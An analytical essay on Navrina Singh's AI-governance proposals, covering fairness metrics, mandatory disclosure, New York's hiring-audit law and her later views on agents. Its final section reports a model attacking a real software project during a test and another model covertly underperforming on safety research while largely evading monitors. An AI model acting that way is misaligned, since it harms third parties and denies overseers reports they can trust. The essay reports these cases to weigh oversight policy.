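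### Her testimony to the House

Singh testified to a House subcommittee in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022), she argued that testing an AI system once can't show that it is responsible. A hiring program might treat applicants fairly in its maker's tests but not when an employer uses it for a different kind of job. She therefore wanted companies to evaluate a system at every stage, from design to everyday use, and to report what they found.

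She also wanted Congress to require companies to disclose how their AI systems perform. She told the House Science Committee that companies were keeping their results private partly because they didn't know how their competitors' systems performed. The first company to publish an error rate may look bad only because nobody else has published one. If every company had to publish, buyers and regulators could learn what a normal result looks like, agree on benchmarks and eventually turn those into enforceable standards.

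Representative Jake LaTurner asked how Congress could set benchmarks for fairness if, as Singh also argued, no single measure suits every system. She pointed to NIST's work with industry and to reporting rules that depend on how a system is used. Her answer left open who should choose the measure for each use. Representative Bill Foster doubted that regulators could keep up with AI, especially agents that learn from other agents. Charles Isbell, the dean of computing at Georgia Tech, agreed, saying the problems were growing exponentially while the solutions grew linearly. Singh was more hopeful and thought standards were starting to converge.

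Her weakest argument was that regulation would not drive US companies abroad or make AI stagnate. She called that idea a "false premise" because the companies she worked with kept saying they wanted safe, fair and compliant systems. But companies that talk to a seller of governance software probably welcome rules more than most, and she gave no figures on companies that had moved or stayed. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, told the same hearing that prescriptive regulation of AI was premature.

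Singh also argued that bias costs companies money. One of her examples was a lender's system that gave a wife much less credit than her husband, although they shared an address and a joint income. Another was a recruitment system, trained mainly on men's résumés, that ranked résumés lower if they contained the word "women's". She cited a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group in which leaders in responsible AI were nearly three times as likely as other companies to see business benefits from it. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better both at responsible AI and at business in general.

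### Loans and cancer scans

Singh's best argument against a single rule for fairness is that loans and cancer scans need different ones. Loans call for similar approval rates across groups (parity of outcomes), while scans call for equal accuracy (parity of performance). The invented figures below show why parity of outcomes would be the wrong measure for scans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
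| People scanned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with cancer | 50 | 10 |
| Cancers the program finds | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Share of cancers found | 90% | 90% |
| Share of people flagged | 4.5% | 0.9% |

The program finds 90% of the cancers in both groups, so it has parity of performance. But it flags people in Group A five times as often, so it fails badly on parity of outcomes. Equalising the flags would hurt patients and help nobody, because a hospital would have to raise 36 false alarms in Group B or ignore 36 of the cancers it now finds in Group A.

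Even within one kind of parity, the right measure depends on which mistake does more harm. Singh said, for example, that a program that detects cancer should above all avoid missing cancers at different rates in different groups, while a phone that recognises its owner's face should above all avoid letting in strangers.

The loan example is less clear-cut than she made it sound. If people in one group repay less often, perhaps because employers pay them less, an accurate program will approve fewer of them. Equal approval rates would then mean lending to more people who can't repay. A government may still prefer roughly equal lending, for instance to avoid compounding past discrimination. But that is a moral and political choice, and data scientists can't settle it by testing.

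Somebody therefore has to choose the measure, and Singh told both the House and the Senate that the organisation building a system should be consulted about "acceptable" measures of performance. But developers may favour measures on which they do well. A developer who reported only accuracy could make a program that never flags anyone look excellent, because it would be right about 95% of the people in Group A and 99% of those in Group B while missing every cancer.

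In Singh's defence, consulting developers is different from letting them decide, and they often know about weaknesses that an outsider would miss. A regulator could use that knowledge and limit the risk by fixing a minimum set of measures before testing starts and letting developers add to it. Singh asked for standards that would partly do this, but she did not say who should make the final decision when a developer and a regulator disagree.

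### What she added in the Senate statement

By November 2023, Singh was asking for much more in her written statement to a Senate forum on AI. She wanted disclosure from every company in the AI supply chain, including those that make foundation models, supply computing infrastructure or build applications. She also recommended impact assessments before a system goes into use. These would cover the system's performance, robustness and fairness, explain how it works, and describe the risks it might pose, including unintended ones.

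She also wanted to require companies to disclose what percentage of their investment went to AI safety and governance. That figure would be hard to interpret. A company spending $10 million of a $1 billion budget on safety would report 1%, while a start-up spending $1 million of $10 million would report 10%. Companies could also raise their percentage by relabelling ordinary quality testing as safety work. Buyers would learn more from the evaluations, which she also wanted companies to publish.

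Singh proposed "AI assurance sandboxes" to help companies that had trouble complying. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company tests its system and gets advice from regulators. Participating companies would have a "grace period" without penalties for early mistakes, which Singh considered inevitable in such a new field. She did not say how long the period should last or whether a company could use its system on real applicants or patients during it. If it could, those people would suffer from the mistakes.

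Singh agreed that existing agencies should get the staff and money to oversee AI in their own fields, but thought they might not act early enough on generative AI. She therefore proposed an independent agency or a Cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI, including foundation models. It would also oversee research investment and coordinate national strategy. An office with all these jobs might hesitate to restrict a leading American model, because it would also be responsible for American leadership in AI.

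### Did disclosure work in New York?

New York City's Local Law 144 partly tests Singh's idea, because it makes employers publish bias audits of their hiring software without setting a score they have to reach. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, because the city kept no public collection and employers posted the audits in different places.

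They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), is named for the difficulty of interpreting such a gap. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

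The published results were hard to compare. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the scores came from a random-number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers, often without showing how much came from the one that posted the audit. 54% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the ratio compares each group with the group that did best.

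Missing data was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range of impact ratios in such cases by assuming that everyone whose details were missing belonged to one group. The retailer's program described earlier recommended 180 of 600 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%), an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose it also ranked 100 people who did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the program rejected them all, it recommended 84 of 500 women, or 16.8%. If it recommended them all, it recommended 184 of 500, or 36.8%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23, so the audit couldn't show which sex was recommended at a higher rate.

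Under those extreme assumptions, 70% of the real ratios the team could check might have been below 0.8, the usual warning level. The share fell to 28% when the team assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to a program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules did not specify whether to audit the program alone or the whole hiring decision, including the people who use its rankings.

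The city did little to correct these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit covered the law's first two years and that the city has promised to improve. DCI has a stake in the law, as it was the auditor for a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

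New York's law therefore produced published audits but no benchmark that applicants or buyers could rely on. Singh had asked for more than this law provides, including reports that are specific, regular and transparent. But she had also told the House that reporting "is the step that gets us to standards", and New York's experience suggests that some standards have to come first. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a common machine-readable format, a public collection run by the regulator, and a permanent record of old audits, which some employers had overwritten with new ones.

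### Her commercial interest

Mandatory disclosure would create demand for Credo AI's software, which produces many of the documents Singh wanted the law to require. In the Senate statement, she offered the company's AI Trust Reports as one way to provide the transparency she sought. Her argument that every use needs its own rules also suits the company, because customers need policy packs more when rules vary widely.

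Singh was open about her commercial interest. Both statements introduce her as Credo AI's founder and describe what it sells. Her interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other people, and some of it supports her. Gerchick and colleagues, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, also want stronger disclosure laws. Their version might be worse for Credo AI's business than hers, since a simple public form that every employer fills in the same way would leave less for software to interpret.

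### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Singh praised the Trump administration's plan for AI in an article she wrote with Akanksha Ray, *America's AI Action Plan* (Singh and Ray, 2025). They agreed with the White House that slow adoption was holding AI back more than any shortage of models, and that distrust was one cause of the slow adoption. They cited a survey in which 32% of American adults trusted AI, compared with 50–77% in Asia-Pacific countries. The survey doesn't show that better governance would close this gap.

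The article argues that federal agencies should write privacy, data security and transparency into their contracts for AI, which would bind only companies that sell to the government. It does not go as far as asking for a new regulator or mandatory public disclosure. It also warns that the agencies' chief AI officers may lack the money and staff to do their jobs.

Her tone had also changed. In 2022 she told the House that the United States should not focus on building "the most powerful system the fastest", and that it would lose its chance to lead if it moved quickly just to get ahead. In 2025 she and Ray wrote that America would "win the AI race" through trust. The two positions are compatible, and she was already calling responsible AI a competitive advantage in 2022, but the later article contains much less about people whom AI might harm.

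In January 2026, after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Singh warned in *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026* (2026) that companies were giving AI agents more freedom than they could supervise. She wanted every agent to have a named human owner. She also wanted companies to monitor agents while they run, record how they reach their decisions, and install "circuit breakers" that can stop a group of agents when something goes wrong. She was applying her 2022 argument about continuous testing to systems that act without waiting for a person.

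She recommended letting staff disclose their use of shadow AI without fear of punishment. She still favoured sandboxes and rules for each sector, and rejected what she called the "peanut butter approach" of applying identical requirements to every system. She also wanted strong regulation to protect children. But as in 2025, she did not call for a new agency or mandatory disclosure.

The main difference is who would make companies act. In 2023 it was Congress and a regulator, while in the later articles it is mostly customers and the companies' own leaders. Singh does not explain the change in these articles, and she may not have changed her mind. She wrote the earlier statements for legislators and the later articles for potential customers, and by 2025 the White House was promoting faster adoption of AI.

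### State laws and catastrophic risk

Singh does not appear to have said publicly, under her own name, whether federal law should override state AI laws. Credo AI responded in December 2025, when the White House issued an executive order intended to limit such laws. Its unsigned statement, *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort to Advance a National AI* (2025), neither supports nor opposes an override. It advises companies to prepare for state, federal and international rules and offers to help the government design a national framework. Neutrality is convenient for Credo AI because it can sell compliance software to customers facing different state laws and also hopes to work with the government on a national framework.

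Her views on catastrophic risk are also unclear. She doesn't discuss whether AI could cause a global catastrophe in her two statements to Congress or her 2025 and 2026 articles, although the regulator she proposed could have dealt with that risk. At the 2022 hearing, Representative Brad Sherman asked the panel whether anyone was researching how to prevent AI from becoming self-aware and ambitious. Two other witnesses answered, but Singh did not. When Representative Jerry McNerney asked her how to stop AI from taking over more and more human decisions, she recommended investing in education and retraining.

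### Can businesses govern agents by themselves?

In the invitation to its 2026 summit, Credo AI describes governing AI agents as a problem for businesses, not researchers. The invitation is unsigned, but the claim resembles the view Singh expressed after Davos that agents fail because organisations "deploy more autonomy than they can govern".

Two reports from late 2026 count against this argument. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a model that attacked a real software project during a test. In replays, the institute found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's monitors had mostly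 missed this, and the company had not found the exact cause.

A business can't solve those problems by appointing an owner for each agent. If a retailer's hiring agent quietly did poor work on some applications, its owner would probably be less likely to notice than OpenAI was with its own model. But the owner could still require a recruiter's approval for every rejection, or cut off the agent's access to the applicant database. These limits reduce the damage even when nobody understands why the agent misbehaved, and the retailer can set them without waiting for researchers.
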